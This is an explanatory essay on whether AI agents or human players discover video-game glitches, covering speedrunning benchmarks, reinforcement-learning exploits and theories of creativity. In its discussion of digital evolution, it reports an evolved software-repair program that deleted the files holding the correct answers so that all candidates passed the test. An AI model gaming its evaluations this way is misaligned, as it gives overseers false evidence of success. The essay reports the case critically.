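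For each version of the game, the researchers recruited 120 new players online. They told the players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but didn't tell them the goal. Players had up to 30 minutes and earned a dollar for finishing.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
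| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| All these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 | About nine times the original |

Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did with plain blocks. People were slowed down more when they couldn't tell which things were objects than when they couldn't tell what the objects were.

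Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on smaller versions of the game to check that the new versions weren't just harder to see. The agent did about equally well when they disguised the objects or the platforms, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. They attribute the increase to the agent's type of neural network, which treats similar parts of an image in similar ways. The averages include only training runs that succeeded, so they don't show whether some versions made the agent fail more often.

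The same knowledge that helps people finish a game can stop them from exploring it. In another experiment, Dubey and colleagues put a robot and a princess in a very simple game and hid rewards in the empty space. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. Over 30 runs, an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

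This resembles how an agent might find a glitch that people had missed, but the evidence is limited. The game contained no fault, and the players had no reason to suspect the empty space held anything. Experienced glitch hunters would probably have looked there, since they routinely try places where nothing is supposed to happen.

Later work suggests that people depend less on familiar pictures than on assumptions about how games work. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) studied 300 people playing 90 small games whose objects were plain coloured blocks. People typically learned a game in a few minutes, or several hundred actions. On 67 of the games, they were more than 100 times as efficient as an improved version of DQN, as measured by how many levels a player completed and how few actions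 that took.

Tsividis and colleagues also wrote a program that starts with human-like assumptions about objects, causes and goals. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. It explores by planning ways to bring together kinds of objects it hasn't yet seen touch, much as a glitch hunter tries combinations the programmers may not have tested.

The program is limited to certain kinds of rules, such as how an object moves or what happens when two kinds of object meet. The wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* depends on the order in which the game moves Mario and checks for blocks, so no such rule explains it. People who think of a game as a set of objects have the same difficulty, which is one reason glitch hunters watch memory values and read disassembled code.

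### Playing to finish

Professional testers can also finish a game without seeing much of it. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared three experienced testers with several programs on two online role-playing games with known bugs. One program was their own version of Wuji, the NetEase system that rewards both progress and exploration.

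In the first game, the testers completed every task but reached an average of only 27 percent of the game states the researchers counted. Wuji completed 74 percent of its attempts and reached 63 percent of the states. It found five bugs, compared with the testers' two. The comparison was uneven because each tester played a subset of the tasks three times, while Wuji's results came from five separate training runs.

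In one of Wuji's tasks, the player could use an item from the inventory or by pressing a button on the screen. Only the button froze the game, and Wuji always used the inventory. A trained agent can therefore miss a bug for much the same reason a person does, because it keeps doing what has worked.

Different people miss different bugs. Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019), in *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, planted 45 bugs in three small games and had 15 people test them. Together, the testers found every bug in one game and 90 percent in each of the other two, but no individual found them all. *Enhancing the Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for Video Game Testing* (2020) reports that individual testers of one game found only about half as many bugs as the group. A large speedrunning community likewise finds bugs in a popular game that individual players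 miss.

Boredom also keeps people from some discoveries. So many players gave up on the hardest version of Dubey and colleagues' game that the researchers raised the pay to $2.25. Few people would hop around a finished *Q\*bert* pyramid for long unless they noticed the score climbing, but an agent can keep going even when the score isn't changing.

But people can be very patient when they expect a result. Marbler played an 86-hour run of *Super Mario 64*, and threecreepio worked on the Minus World for months. Boredom is therefore more likely to make people miss glitches that nobody has a reason to suspect than glitches that just take a long time to find.

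People also ignore things that don't serve their goal. To a speedrunner, the platform in *Montezuma's Revenge* that takes a key and gives points would look like a hazard.

### Is the comparison fair?

An agent may have played a modified version of a game for the equivalent of centuries, trying to score points that speedrunners don't care about. These differences might explain why only one side found a particular glitch, in which case the discovery is weak evidence about how either side searches.

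An agent's score can depend heavily on the test conditions. Some researchers stop Atari games after 5 minutes and others after 30. Toromanoff and colleagues note that this difference alone can make one score six times as high as the other in games where the agent never dies.

How well an agent seems to play also depends on which human it is compared with, since it can easily beat the player researchers usually choose and still be far behind the best. Researchers often use a scale on which random play scores 0 percent and a particular human player scores 100 percent. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the median world record on this scale was about 4,400 percent. When they set the world records at 100 percent instead, their best agent's median score was only 3.1 percent.

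Equal hours of play would also not give people and agents equal experience. In the *Sonic* benchmark, four people practised for two hours and then played each test level for an hour. They scored 7,438 points on average. The best agent scored 3,128, although it played each test level for a million decisions, or about 18.5 hours, after far longer training on other levels. But the people already had experience of gravity and walls, and probably of other video games.

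In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) list seven kinds of fairness in contests between humans and machines. Two concern what each side can see and do. The others cover practice, knowledge received from others, computing power, emotions and fatigue, and common sense. They conclude that a contest could be completely fair only if the machine were essentially equivalent to a human with a human history.

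DeepMind tried to remove one difference between human players and AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar could at first observe the whole map at once, apart from areas the game hides from players, and it beat two professionals in private matches. DeepMind then made it move its view around the map as people do, and it lost a public match to one of those professionals. A single match can't show whether the restriction caused the loss.

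Agents and humans look for glitches under different conditions, which is a good reason not to conclude that either is simply better at finding them. But the difference in conditions may explain why one side missed a particular glitch. An experiment could test this by changing one condition at a time.

| Difference | Could an experiment equalise it? |
|---|---|
| Version of the game | Yes, with identical copies |
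| Buttons, menus and reset | Yes, by giving the agent the full controls |
| Timing | Yes, if both sides can choose an input for every frame |
| Save states | Yes, by giving them to both sides or neither |
| Goal | Mostly, though people may still get distracted or bored |
| Experience | Partly, with a new game and equal hours |
| Expectations about objects | Partly, by disguising them |
| Computing power | No, because there is no agreed way to measure a brain's |

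Researchers could give both sides the same goal of reaching a certain point in as few frames as possible, which is how Fujinuma and colleagues score agents. This would suit speedrunners, but it would make agents less likely to find glitches that only earn points. A second round with score as the goal would show how much of the difference between the glitches each side finds comes from their goals.

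Ariyurek and colleagues came fairly close to such an experiment, because people and agents tested the same games for the same planted bugs. But some agents received a diagram of the intended course of the game, and an automatic checker compared what happened with the designers' rules. The human testers knew only the rules and goals.

Their results also show that an agent's instructions affect how many bugs it finds. In the second game, an agent that followed only the intended routes found just over 40 percent of the bugs, but still did better than half of the individual testers. In all three games, agents found more bugs when they also tried things that shouldn't work, such as walking through walls.

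A simpler experiment would train two copies of the same agent on one game, giving one the usual short list of actions and the other every button, the menus and reset. The second copy could reach glitches that the first could not, but it would have so many more sequences of actions to search that it might find fewer glitches overall in the same amount of training.

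## Do language-model agents, which have read about glitches, change the comparison?

Unlike the *Q\*bert* agent and Go-Explore, language-model agents can start from what people have written about a game. That could help them find glitches, but the most detailed test so far reports faster runs and no new glitches. Their reading also makes it harder to tell whether they discovered a glitch or remembered it.

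A large language model is a program trained on a huge collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a game controller, a file editor or a way to run other programs. The training text probably includes speedrunners' guides, wiki pages and forum posts about popular games, since many of these are public.

### What reading adds

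An agent that has read the Atari Compendium's instructions for the treasure room curse in *Montezuma's Revenge* could try the trick as soon as it reaches the room, whereas Go-Explore had to find it through random button presses.

A language model can also read a game's code. The crash in *The Lost Levels* comes from a search that doesn't stop at the end of a list, a common programming mistake that a reader can recognise without playing. The model can then write down a prediction and design a test for it, much as glitch hunters do.

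But what people write can discourage a search as well as guide it. A model that had learned from experts that arbitrary code execution was impossible in the original *Super Mario Bros.* might never have checked whether they were right, but threecreepio did.

Models can also mix up what they have read. Fujinuma and colleagues cite a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro confused two versions of *Pokémon* and expected to need tea where the game required soda. The same kind of mistake could lead an agent to try a glitch that its version of a game doesn't have. The ladder glitch in *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, works on the Commodore 64 but not on the Atari 2600.

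### SpeedrunBench

In 2025, it was news when a language model finished a long game at all. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue* on 2 May of that year after 813 hours, while an independent developer kept modifying the software that connected it to the game. SpeedrunBench, by researchers at the company Patronus AI and two universities, measures how fast agents can finish a game.

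The revised version of October 2026 covers nine games, one fewer than the first. Most tests use only part of a game, such as the first level of a platform game or the route to the first gym badge in *Pokémon*. The models date mostly from June to August 2026. Fujinuma and colleagues tested them in three settings:

- **Online:** The agent looks at the screen and chooses the next action or a short series of actions.
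- **Offline from scratch:** The agent writes the inputs for the whole run, frame by frame, and a program replays them. The agent learns how many frames it took to reach the goal or, if it failed, how far it got. It then edits the list and tries again, usually for 200 turns.
- **Offline from a seed:** The agent does the same, but starts with a recording that already reaches the goal.

The offline settings are close to making a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), except that the agent doesn't need to see the screen.

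In the online test on *Pokémon Blue*, Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames to earn the first badge, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record for the same point is about 40,435 frames. At 60 frames per second, that is about 11 minutes for the human and 44 for Opus 5. The record comes from a "glitchless" run, so glitches don't explain the gap. Opus 5 was slower partly because it twice lost all its usable Pokémon in battle, which sends the player back.

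#### How a slow route held agents back

*SuperTux* is a free platform game similar to *Super Mario Bros.* For the seeded test on its first level, the researchers used a recording of a slow run by GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 9,498 frames. Agents that started with this recording did much worse than agents that started with nothing. In a further test, agents with the same recording could try up to 200 versions of the run themselves before submitting one each turn.

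| Model | From scratch | From the slow recording | Slow recording, up to 200 trials per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,951 | 9,094 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2,087 | 8,412 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | Did not finish | 8,887 | 2,228 |

All figures are in frames, so lower is better. The best result, 1,847, is within 7 percent of the human record, about two seconds slower.

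The slow recording was full of failed attempts. A chart in the paper's first version shows an improvement from cutting failed lives, which reduced deaths from 13 to 2. A person would probably have thrown such a recording away. The agents kept making small edits to it, perhaps because each input belongs to a particular frame. Removing one section shifts every later input, so a jump that used to clear an enemy may now hit it.

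The number of trials mattered far more than the choice of model. The seeded runs in the table differed by about 1,000 frames with one trial per turn, while every model tested improved by more than 6,600 frames with up to 200 trials per turn.

But the extra trials mostly made up for the bad start. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could use up to 40,000 trials (200 × 200) in the last column, compared with 200 in the first, and finished only 71 frames faster. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly worse than it had from scratch. Kimi K3 was the exception, improving by about 500 frames.

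Small differences between the models are unreliable. In the first version of their paper, Fujinuma and colleagues reported a best from-scratch result of 1,844 frames. GLM 5.2 finished the level from scratch in that version and Gemini 3.7 Flash didn't, while the later version has these two results reversed. But in both versions, no agent that started from the slow recording with one trial per turn got below 8,412 frames.

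The most extensive search was on the first level of *Super Mario Land*, where GLM 5.2 came within 3 percent of the human record after 220,000 trials in about 114 hours. That is about one trial every two seconds, so the model had probably written a program to generate them. If so, it is hard to tell, as with the JaffarPlus runs, how much of the result came from understanding the level and how much from trying many inputs.

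No agent matched the human record in any game within the usual limits, and the best model took, on average, more than twice as long as the record. In *Civilization*, no agent shortened its run.

#### Three frames off an old speedrun

The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a full TAS of *Super Mario Bros.* that was already close to optimal, an 18,834-frame run that Bisqwit published in 2003. After 200 turns, the model had cut three frames, or a twentieth of a second. In a separate test, merging two very good runs produced one 26 frames faster than the better of the two.

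Neither result is a record for the game. Fujinuma and colleagues note in their references that TASVideos lists the 2003 run as obsolete, which means a better one has replaced it. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have learned about later runs from its training text. The paper doesn't say which inputs the model changed, so the three frames could have come from a known trick or from tidier movement.

#### Did any agent find a glitch?

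The paper reports no new glitch. It lists discovery among the abilities a speedrunning agent needs and gives the example of the code-execution glitch that people found in *Super Mario Bros.* after 40 years.

An agent can miss even a trick that people have already found. In *Mario Kart 64*, the human record on the test track uses a shortcut that skips most of the course, but every agent drove the long way round. No agent could finish the track from scratch, so they all relied on a recording of an ordinary lap. Small edits to such a lap are unlikely to produce a jump over a wall or another large skip.

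If the models had read about the shortcut, they failed to turn that knowledge into working inputs. A description such as "jump here" leaves out the speed, angle and timing, which players learn by practising. The researchers didn't test the models' knowledge of the shortcut, so the models may never have read about it.

The benchmark is still weak evidence that language models can't find glitches. Most tests allowed 200 attempts, while eien86's search of *Pac-Man Championship Edition* made about nine trillion. The agents were also trying to finish quickly, so they had little reason to investigate a strange event that didn't immediately save time. One of MUGG's biggest finds began with a glitch that MUGG had at first dismissed.

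### How much do the models remember?

A model that plays a famous game well may be using what it has read about that game rather than working anything out. Researchers call this contamination, because the training text may contain answers to the test.

To test for recall, the researchers paired *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, a free game of the same type that people have written much less about. Agents edited a recording of each game, and the researchers measured how many frames the agents saved on the way to the first gym. A large advantage in *Pokémon* would suggest that the models were using what they remembered.

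The two versions of the paper point in opposite directions:

| | Best gain on *Pokémon* | Best gain on *Tuxemon* |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 24.4% (Kimi K3) | 5.9% (GLM 5.3) |
| October 2026 version | Under 1% | 6.9% (GLM 5.3) |

Fujinuma and colleagues attributed Kimi K3's 24.4 percent improvement to avoiding a defeat at the gym. That improvement need not reflect remembered knowledge, since an agent can see that losing a battle wastes time without having read about *Pokémon*. In the revised test, no model saved even 1 percent, possibly because each had only one trial per turn.

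The revised results don't rule out memory either. Every model found at least a slightly faster route in *Pokémon*, but four of the ten never submitted a run that reached the gym in *Tuxemon*. Knowing the game may have helped the models avoid breaking a working run, even if it didn't help them shorten it much. Or the *Tuxemon* recording may have been easier to break.

Fujinuma and colleagues also compared how the ten models ranked on the two games and found a correlation of −0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. They consider this consistent with popular games being in the training text. But with only ten models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.5, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction. The ranking on *Pokémon* also depends on differences of less than 1 percent.

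The main problem is that the two tests differ in more than how well known the games are. The *Pokémon* recording came from an agent that had lost two battles and the *Tuxemon* recording came from a script, so they could contain very different amounts of wasted time. A better test would use the same game twice, once as released and once with new names, new pictures and a rearranged map. Dubey and colleagues changed a game's appearance in a similar way to study what human players assume.

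For glitches, the best safeguard is to test the model on a game or fault it can't have read about. Researchers could plant faults in an existing game, or use a game released after the model's training text was collected. They could also use a glitch that people found after the text was collected. LuigiSidekick posted the crash in *The Lost Levels* on 13 March 2025, so a model trained only on older text could not have learned about it. If that model found the fault from the game's code, without hints about where to look, the discovery would be independent.

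### The PokéAgent Challenge

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition held in the second half of 2025, which gives a direct comparison between language models and reinforcement learning. In the speedrunning track, agents had to play *Pokémon Emerald* from the start and beat the first gym leader. Of the 22 teams that made valid submissions, six succeeded.

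| Player | Time (hours:minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner in the comparison | 0:18:00 |
| Heatz, the winning team | 0:40:13 |
| Average human player | 1:22:05 |
| Best entry that relied on a language model throughout | 1:29:17 |
| Organisers' own agent, using Gemini 3 Flash | About 2:24:00 on average |

Heatz combined the two approaches. A language model divided the route into smaller goals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. A team from Hamburg came second using reinforcement learning without a language model. Urdu (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025*, identifies the Hamburg team's method as a form of proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI had also used for the *Sonic* agent that slipped through walls.

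The language models were at a disadvantage partly because the game kept running while they chose what to do. The team Deepest finished in 649 actions, compared with 1,608 for Heatz, but came fifth on time.

The models also needed added software for memory, planning and reading the screen. Karten and colleagues report that models without it made almost no progress. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

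The results provide little evidence about glitches. Agents had to pass 15 milestones to complete the route, so using a glitch to skip some of them might have left the run incomplete. Karten and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between agents and human speedrunners to finding the way efficiently, avoiding obstacles and doing things in the best order. Agents could improve at all of these without using a glitch.

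### Reading the code

A language model may be more useful to glitch hunters as a reader of code than as a player. Newer models can already use technical information about a game. Downing (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, reports that OpenAI's model cleared a starting area in 40 minutes without dying. It used database files and messages from the game's server instead of looking at the screen. The model used this data to play the game as intended.

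Language models also help with decompilation, in which programmers reconstruct readable source code from a finished game. Programmers check their work by compiling the new code and comparing the result with the original byte by byte. In December 2025, Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, described a project whose leader was reconstructing *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game, with the help of Claude Opus 4.5.

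The share of matching code rose from 20 to 25 percent in the 75 days between 3 September and 17 November, then to 45 percent in the 15 days to 2 December. The second rise was about 20 times as fast. The pace may not have lasted, because the model worked on the simpler functions first.

Decompilation makes a game's code easier to search for glitches, though it doesn't find them by itself. For most games, nobody has produced readable code, so faster decompilation could make the kind of investigation that followed the *Lost Levels* crash possible for many more of them.

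Outside games, language models have found faults that people had long overlooked. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports that a model found a security flaw in EDK II, software that starts up many servers. Google also found the flaw. So a model could plausibly find an old fault in a game's code too.

To use a fault in the code, players also need a sequence of inputs that exploits it. A model could propose one, but someone would have to test it in an emulator and preferably on a real console. The result can depend on hardware timing that can't be determined from the game's code alone, as in the original *Super Mario Bros.*

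### What speedrunning rules allow

Many speedrunners value the discovery of a glitch as much as the time it saves. Marshall describes finding a new route, trick or bug as one of the most exciting moments in a community, and one that becomes rarer as a game gets older. If language models start to find glitches, players will have to decide how to credit the models and whether to use the glitches.

For live runs, speedrun.com's *Site Rules* forbid save states, frame advance and outside tools that monitor the game's memory. A player therefore couldn't have a model read the memory and give advice during the run, but the rules wouldn't stop the player from practising a glitch that a model had found beforehand.

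TASVideos requires a submitted run to be the submitter's own work. It isn't clear how this rule applies to a run written by a language model. The site has accepted runs produced by a program called JaffarPlus, so a submitter can let software choose the inputs, but eien86 had written that program and set its goals. Someone who only asked a commercial model for a faster run would have a weaker claim to authorship.

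The site also bans glitches that work only because of a fault in the emulator. An agent that learns in an emulator can't tell from its score whether a glitch comes from the game or the emulator, so a person would still have to check.

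## Is a glitch found by blind search a discovery, or only a lucky hit?

The answer depends on whether a discovery only has to be new and useful, or the finder must also have some grasp of why it works. When the *Q\*bert* agent got the pyramid to blink, it made a discovery only by the looser standard. Box surfing is harder to judge, because the seekers could repeat it in many randomly arranged worlds.

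### Anything new that works

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories about programs that evolve solutions by copying them, varying the copies and keeping the best. The stories were selected from 90 submissions, so they show that such programs surprise their makers, but not how often.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* calls a result creative if it is original and effective. It argues that biological evolution meets this standard without foresight or intention, and that it would be parochial not to call evolution creative when a human who invented the same things would be. Its examples include *Q\*bert* exploits and a glitch from the development of *NERO*, a game in which players train robots that evolve during play. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around them, but the robots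 consistently evolved to wiggle straight up the walls, using a little-known bug in the game's engine.

One objection is that "effective" here means only that the result scored well. In another of the stories, a program was supposed to evolve repairs for faulty software. One candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which it and all the other candidates got perfect scores on the test, though it had not discovered how to repair the software.

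The objection is weaker for glitches because the fault itself is the finding, and the candidate did expose a real flaw in the test. But Lehman and colleagues say they adopted their definition to avoid a philosophical quagmire, so the definition can't settle whether discovery requires more.

### Campbell's case for blindness

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that people also reach new ideas by producing variations without knowing which will work, then keeping those that do. He called this blind variation and selective retention, and considered it "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge" (quoted in Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles*).

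The argument is that trying an idea teaches you something new only if you don't already know it will work, in which case you have to try it to find out. A search that works through every option in a fixed order is as blind as a random one. OnehundredthCoin's test of all 256 values of a byte in *Super Mario Bros.* was blind because nobody knew which values, if any, would help.

Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, expresses the idea as a formula with three quantities, each between 0 and 1. The probability that the idea comes up at the start is p, its eventual usefulness is u, and v is how much the person knew about that usefulness in advance. The creativity of the idea is then

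c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Suppose two people find the same glitch using a very unlikely sequence of inputs (p = 0.01), and it works perfectly (u = 1). The first had no idea it would work (v = 0), so c = 0.99 × 1 × 1 = 0.99. The second had good reasons to expect it to work (v = 0.8), so c = 0.99 × 1 × 0.2, or about 0.2. The formula gives the second person about a fifth as much credit as the first, even though the second understood more.

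Simonton accepts this result and separates creativity from expertise. A blind hit is creative, and what the finder learns from it becomes expertise, which makes the next use of the idea routine. Simonton also warns that someone who knows only that an idea works should find out why, since it may be a fluke that depends on unreliable circumstances. The *Q\*bert* agent's trick, which failed in 22 of 30 test games, fits that warning.

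Critics of Campbell object that people don't search blindly. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings of the word:

- **Random:** every variation is equally likely.
- **Undirected:** a variation's usefulness has no influence on whether it comes up. Biologists mean this when they call mutations blind.
- **Unjustified:** nobody knows in advance whether the variation will be any good.

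The changes that canonical ES made to the *Q\*bert* network were undirected because the program drew them without regard to the score. A glitch hunter's attempts are usually unjustified but directed. MUGG, for example, tries to make two events happen at once because programmers tend to overlook such combinations, so these attempts are more likely to be useful. Kronfeldner argues that if "blind" means only "unjustified", hardly anyone would disagree with Campbell, and the dispute is mostly about whether to use a biological word for facts both sides accept.

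Simonton replies that an idea can be partly guided and partly blind. That seems right for glitch hunting, but accepting it means granting that people and evolving programs differ in how much guidance they have.

Gabora (2013) raises another objection, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch changed the standard by which Picasso judged the next, so the sketches did not all compete by one standard. Similarly, in the work on the Minus World, what threecreepio learned from the failed vine glitch changed where the search went next. By contrast, all 798 copies of the *Q\*bert* network competed on the same score in every update, and no result could change the goal of the search.

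### Seeing the problem differently

Between 1913 and 1920, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler gave chimpanzees on Tenerife problems such as reaching a banana that hung too high. Nearly all of them learned to put a box underneath and climb on it, and one stacked four boxes. According to *Without Miracles*, the chimpanzees often paused and then carried out the whole solution without hesitating. Chickens that had to get around a barrier succeeded only when their frantic running happened to take them to a spot where they could see the way.

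Köhler thought the chimpanzees had come to see the box in a new way, as something to climb, and he called this insight. Scientific American's *Problem-Solving* (1963) likewise says that intelligent solutions often need a sudden shift in how a person views the problem.

One of Köhler's examples shows what such a shift can provide. A rectangle has one corner at the centre of a circle and the opposite corner on the circle, and the problem is to find the length of the diagonal that joins the other two corners. Drawing the other diagonal makes calculation unnecessary, because that diagonal runs from the centre to the circle and is therefore a radius. The two diagonals of a rectangle are equal, so the answer is the radius.

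Someone could get the right number for one drawing by measuring it with a ruler. But the person who drew the second diagonal knows the answer for every such rectangle, and knows that it would fail if the corner were not on the circle. The best argument for requiring insight is that understanding a result lets people apply it to cases nobody has tried.

Campbell's supporters make a good case that insight comes from trial and error. Köhler himself asked why anyone would think of drawing that diagonal before knowing where it would lead. *Without Miracles* suggests that the mind tries one rearrangement after another until it recognises one that works. In-Mind's *Dialectics of Creativity* summarises Campbell's view that insight results from blind variation and doesn't explain anything by itself.

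This reply could be entirely correct without refuting the argument from the rectangle, because how somebody reaches an idea is separate from what they can do with it afterwards. Even if threecreepio remembered by luck that Goombas turn into Buzzy Beetles, the memory was useful only because threecreepio knew which way an enemy had to walk and why.

The philosopher Margaret Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A player who works out an old glitch without having heard of it has made a discovery in the personal sense. The *Q\*bert* agent's jump off the pyramid was new to the agent at most, since players already knew a mirror image of it. The blinking pyramid came closer to being new to history, but the agent understood it no better, so being first is not evidence of understanding.

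Ormerod and Ross argue that researchers have confused the feeling of insight, with its sudden certainty, with the processes that solve the problem. If so, an agent's lack of an "aha" moment matters little in judging whether it made a discovery, and it is better to look at what the finder can do.

### Four tests

Most of what people mean by grasping a glitch comes down to four abilities. The finder can repeat it from new starting points, transfer it to another level or game, predict the conditions under which it will work, and explain it. The table applies these tests to the *Q\*bert* agent's blinking pyramid, the seekers' box surfing and the code-execution glitch in the original *Super Mario Bros.*

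| Test | *Q\*bert* agent | Box-surfing seekers | *Super Mario Bros.* glitch hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Sometimes, in about 8 of 30 games | Yes, in varied layouts, with no published success rate | Yes, but not on every console |
| Transfer | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, they carried the fault over from *The Lost Levels* |
| Predict | No sign of it | Partly, judging by their behaviour | Often, but with some important mistakes |
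| Explain | No | No, though the researchers could | Yes, down to single instructions |

The *Q\*bert* agent does worst, but it shouldn't be marked down for not being tested on other games, because the researchers trained a separate network for each game and had no reason to try this one on others. Its unreliability also has little to do with glitches. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw the same problem in *Breakout*, where their best network learned the same legitimate tunnel strategy as DQN but still lost quickly from other starting conditions.

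The glitch hunters have the strongest claim to a discovery, although they had expected code execution to be impossible in the original game. They could use their explanation to decide where to look but not to predict what they would find, so they still had to search.

People can also fail all four tests. FujiSkunk, the only person who remembered meeting the blinking pyramid bug more than once, ran into it several times but could not repeat it, so the agent did better on the first test. The *Mega Man X2* player who found six ways to skip a miniboss could repeat them but not fully explain them. The tests measure how well a finder has mastered a particular glitch, and people's results vary too.

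### What the hide-and-seek transfer tests measured

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* includes transfer tests, but none of them tested surfing. The tests measured whether training on hide-and-seek helped agents with other tasks in the same simulated world. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents trained by seeking out unfamiliar situations and agents that started from scratch.

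| Test | Task | How hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents |
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to work out, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
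| Construction from Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents that started from scratch, but slower to learn |

The results are mixed, and the differences are small. Most comparisons used only three training runs of each kind.

The shelter result is the most surprising, because these agents had spent millions of episodes building forts. The researchers also tested networks saved at each of the six stages of hide-and-seek. In Lock and Return, networks from the last stage did 20 percent better than those from the first. In the two building tasks, networks from the first stage, before the agents had learned to use any objects, did about as well as later ones.

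Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents carried over useful ways of representing the world but not the skills themselves, which were too entangled with the rest of the network to reuse easily. If fort building did not help with building a shelter, there is little reason to assume that surfing would transfer to a new task. But the tests can't rule it out either, for several reasons:

- Only Sequential Lock had ramps. In the other four tests, an agent had no ramp to help it onto a box, so it could not have surfed in the usual way.
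- In Sequential Lock, surfing might have helped an agent get over a wall, but the researchers reported only the scores, not how the agents crossed.
- The researchers reset the last layer of each network and then trained it on the new task. This measures whether old training speeds up new learning, not whether an agent will use an old trick when it first gets the chance.

The agents also played larger games of hide-and-seek without further training. The hiders' reward fell only gradually with up to six hiders instead of three, or up to four ramps instead of two, and it hardly changed with extra boxes. More boxes should give seekers more to ride on, but the reward depends on everything both teams do, so it doesn't show how often seekers surfed on boxes.

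A proper test would compare the networks saved just before and just after surfing appeared. Researchers could put both, without retraining, in a new task where riding a box is the quickest way to a goal, and count how often each one rides. Any difference would be much easier to attribute to surfing, although the later network would also have had far more practice at everything else.

### Accidents that somebody noticed

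People stumble on glitches, as learning agents do. The discovery of seven of the 17 bugs on MUGG's list began by chance. The *Super Mario Bros.* investigation began with LuigiSidekick's accidental crash in a different game. Any insight in such cases comes after the accident, when somebody notices that it matters and works out what to do with it.

Lehman and colleagues describe the same pattern among researchers. Kenneth Stanley was using Picbreeder, a site where people breed pictures by choosing which ones to combine and vary. He had started from something like an alien face when its eyes drifted downwards and began to look like wheels. A few generations later, the picture had become a car, which he had not been trying to make. He later designed a search method that has no goal and favours whatever is most different from what it has already produced.

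Recognising a discovery often depends on what the observer already knows. Carole Knibbe, then a doctoral student, had a simulation of evolution in which the size of the genome, including the parts that carry no genes, varied with the mutation rate. Knibbe mentioned this to the biologist Laurent Duret as the only clear result, and a trivial one. Duret saw at once that the finding about the parts without genes was new. Simplistic6502 understood the crash LuigiSidekick had encountered in much the same way.

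The *Q\*bert* bug has a similar history. An agent hit on it during training, and people then reproduced it and tried to explain it. If the crash in *The Lost Levels* was the start of a discovery, the agent's hit seems to have been one too. The agent even did more with its find than LuigiSidekick did, because training led it to repeat the trick.

The best reply is that training on a score can reinforce only some kinds of accident. The blinking pyramid was reinforced because it earned points. A crash earns nothing and ends the game, so training would have made the moves leading to it less likely. Simplistic6502 saw the crash's value from general knowledge of consoles, not from the score in this game.

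Programs can be designed to look for crashes, as Wuji is. The designers then decide that a crash is interesting, and the program still reports only the kinds of event on its list. People can change their minds about what is interesting halfway through a search, which may be the larger difference between people and programs.

### What a reliable policy already has

Training helps turn an accident into a discovery by registering a good result and making the same thing more likely next time. In box surfing, a seeker has to drag a box to a locked ramp well before the ride brings any reward, so training must also have made its policy respond to the conditions that make surfing possible.

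The hiders' behaviour supports this, since the same network played both sides. It used loose boxes to surf when it was a seeker, and learned to lock them all in advance when it was a hider. In practice, it had learned that surfing requires an unlocked box, whether or not it represented the reason.

The training program also contained a second network that estimated how much reward was still to come, which is the closest equivalent to Simonton's v. This network seems to have mattered. In the main set-up, it received information about the entire game, including what was hidden from the agents. When the researchers restricted it to what an agent could see, training with the same computing budget never got past the stage where seekers use ramps, so it never reached surfing. But the network's estimate measured only how well things were going, and it could not have learned that surfing earned reward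 until some seeker had surfed.

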